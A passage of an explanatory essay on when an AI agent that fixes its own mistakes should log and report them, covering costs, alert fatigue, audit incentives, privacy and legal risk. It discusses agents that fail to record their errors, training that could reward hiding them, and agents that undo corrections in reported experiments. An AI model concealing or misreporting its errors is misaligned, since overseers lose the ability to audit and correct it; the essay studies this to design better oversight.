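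When the agent makes the first of the 1,460 errors, nobody knows that the others will follow. On its own, that error might not seem worth 20 cents. The company therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of error the agent should record.

### Four cases

The balance looks very different for the four errors in this table.

| Error, repaired by the agent | Value to the user | Value to the maintainer | Value to the overseer | Best choice |
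|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped line in a scratch file | None | None | Almost none | No entry |
| 412 live orders deleted | High, because of the revenue report | High, because of the column name | High | Entry and mention |
| Harmless error every day | None | Low, but may rise | Low | One entry with a running count |
| One error in a system that closes on Friday | Depends on who used the data | None, unless the fault moves elsewhere | Low | Usually a short entry |

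Failing to report the error in the scratch file does almost no harm, because nobody used the mistyped line. Anthropic rates the harm in its coding agent's sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, while deleting rows from a production database scores 7.

For the 412 orders, the value to the user is enough to justify an entry. If there is only a 1% chance that somebody relies on the low revenue figure and makes a $1,000 mistake, a warning that prevents it is worth $10, or 50 times the cost of the entry. The agent should also mention the error in its report, since the user may not look at the entries before forwarding the figure.

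The third case could be an agent that saves an export in the wrong folder every morning, notices, and moves it before anyone looks. A separate entry each day would cost $73 a year, while the fault costs only about $18 a year if each repair wastes five cents of computing. One entry with a running count costs much less and may be useful later. If somebody sets up a job that reads everything in that folder, the error will no longer be harmless, and the count will show that it happens every day.

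In the last case, the agent deletes and restores some rows on Wednesday in a database that the company will switch off on Friday. If no person or program used the rows while they were missing, very little is again lost by not telling the user. But companies usually copy data out of a system before they retire it. If the copy ran while the rows were missing, the new system will lack them, and the user has as much reason to know as with the revenue report. Fixing the column's misleading name would be pointless if the name disappeared with the old database, but it may carry over to the new system.

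The agent is not a reliable judge of which of these cases applies. It may not know that a revenue report reads the orders table at 09:20, and it has just shown that it can misunderstand the company's data. A safer rule would be based on where the error happened. The company could let the agent skip entries for errors in its own scratch folder but require one for errors in any data that other people or programs can read. This would produce some useless entries, but at 20 cents each the company can afford them.

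### If every row is back

The table now has the same contents as if the agent had never deleted anything, but the revenue report is still too low, and the column still has the name that misled the agent.

An exact repair may also be undone later. In the main tests by Dokme and colleagues, agents with a repair plan corrected the error at some point in 168 runs and later undid the correction in 18 of them, or 11%. In a separate test, the researchers corrected the error themselves before the agent continued, and the agent undid that correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. If the 412 orders disappear again next week, the maintainer can learn from an entry that this has happened before and how the agent restored them.

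### More entries than anyone can read

A company with 50 faults like this one would collect 73,000 entries a year, and the few that needed urgent attention could get lost among them. Hospitals have had this problem for years. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 81% of the physicians surveyed felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55% admitted dismissing alerts unread.

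Removing two types of alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, did not significantly change what the physicians prescribed. This suggests that the physicians lost little, though it doesn't prove the alerts had no effect. A company can similarly keep every entry in the record and send people only a few.

Ranking the entries by severity may help. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals that used the same service to check for dangerous drug combinations. Where the software ranked its warnings, doctors accepted the most severe ones 100% of the time, compared with 34% where it didn't. A rate of exactly 100% suggests the doctors may not have been able to refuse, so the ranking may explain only part of the difference.

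A severity label alone is not enough. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Most of these overrides were probably right, because pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half the alerts concerned one pair of blood-thinning treatments.

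Given that last figure, a better remedy for agents may be for the company to group entries by fault. That would turn 73,000 entries into a list of 50 lines, each with a count, which a maintainer could read in a few minutes. The user needs a separate message only when somebody may still be relying on wrong data.

### Penalties for recorded errors

If recorded errors count against an agent, the agent that records the fewest will look best. The bids in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggest that a developer could lose customers if its agent admits errors. If the developer then trains a model to have few recorded errors, it may unintentionally reward the model for not recording its errors.

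The company can reverse the incentive by penalising errors that an agent fails to record. Suppose an agent loses one point for each recorded error. An audit covers 2% of tasks and finds 80% of the errors in them, so an unrecorded error has a 1.6% chance of being found. The penalty for an unrecorded error would have to exceed 62.5 points (1 ÷ 0.016) before recording became the better choice. If recorded errors carry no penalty, any penalty for unrecorded ones is enough. The aviation scheme described earlier similarly protects people, in general, who report their own unintentional violations.

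This doesn't fully solve the problem. An overseer still has to decide whether an agent may issue refunds, and an agent with many recorded errors will probably get fewer permissions, which in effect penalizes it for recording them. The overseer could estimate error rates only from audits and use the agent's records only to learn what kinds of error it makes. That would protect honest recording, but the estimate would then rest on a few audited cases even when hundreds of recorded ones were available. How much precision to give up probably depends on how strongly such scores affect the agent's training, which a company that rents the agent may be unable to find out.

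### Private data and liability

Entries can also spread private data. An outsider could learn little from the list of 412 order numbers, but if the agent had overwritten customers' addresses, the saved wrong state might contain names and home addresses. If a customer asked the company to erase their data, the company would then have one more copy to erase. To limit this, the agent can keep the saved data under the same access rules as the original table and put only a link in the entry. The company can delete the saved data once no report or backup depends on it, and keep the rest of the entry.

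A company's lawyers may have a different worry, because each entry is a written admission that the agent did something wrong. If a customer sued over a lost order, the customer's lawyers might ask for the entries. A list of 1,460 errors from one fault that the company never fixed could look worse in court than no list. This risk is a cost to the company and belongs in the sum with the 20 cents.

Leaving out the entry protects the company less than it seems to, though. The database's change log still shows the deletion and the restoration, and without an entry the company would find it harder to explain that the agent noticed the error within 12 minutes and restored every order 5 minutes later. The entries are most damaging if the company doesn't act on them, which gives the company a reason to rename the column.

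The evidence that creates legal risk for the company also helps a customer whose order went missing. A company may count that evidence as a drawback when it decides what its agents should record, but a regulator making the same decision for all companies should not.
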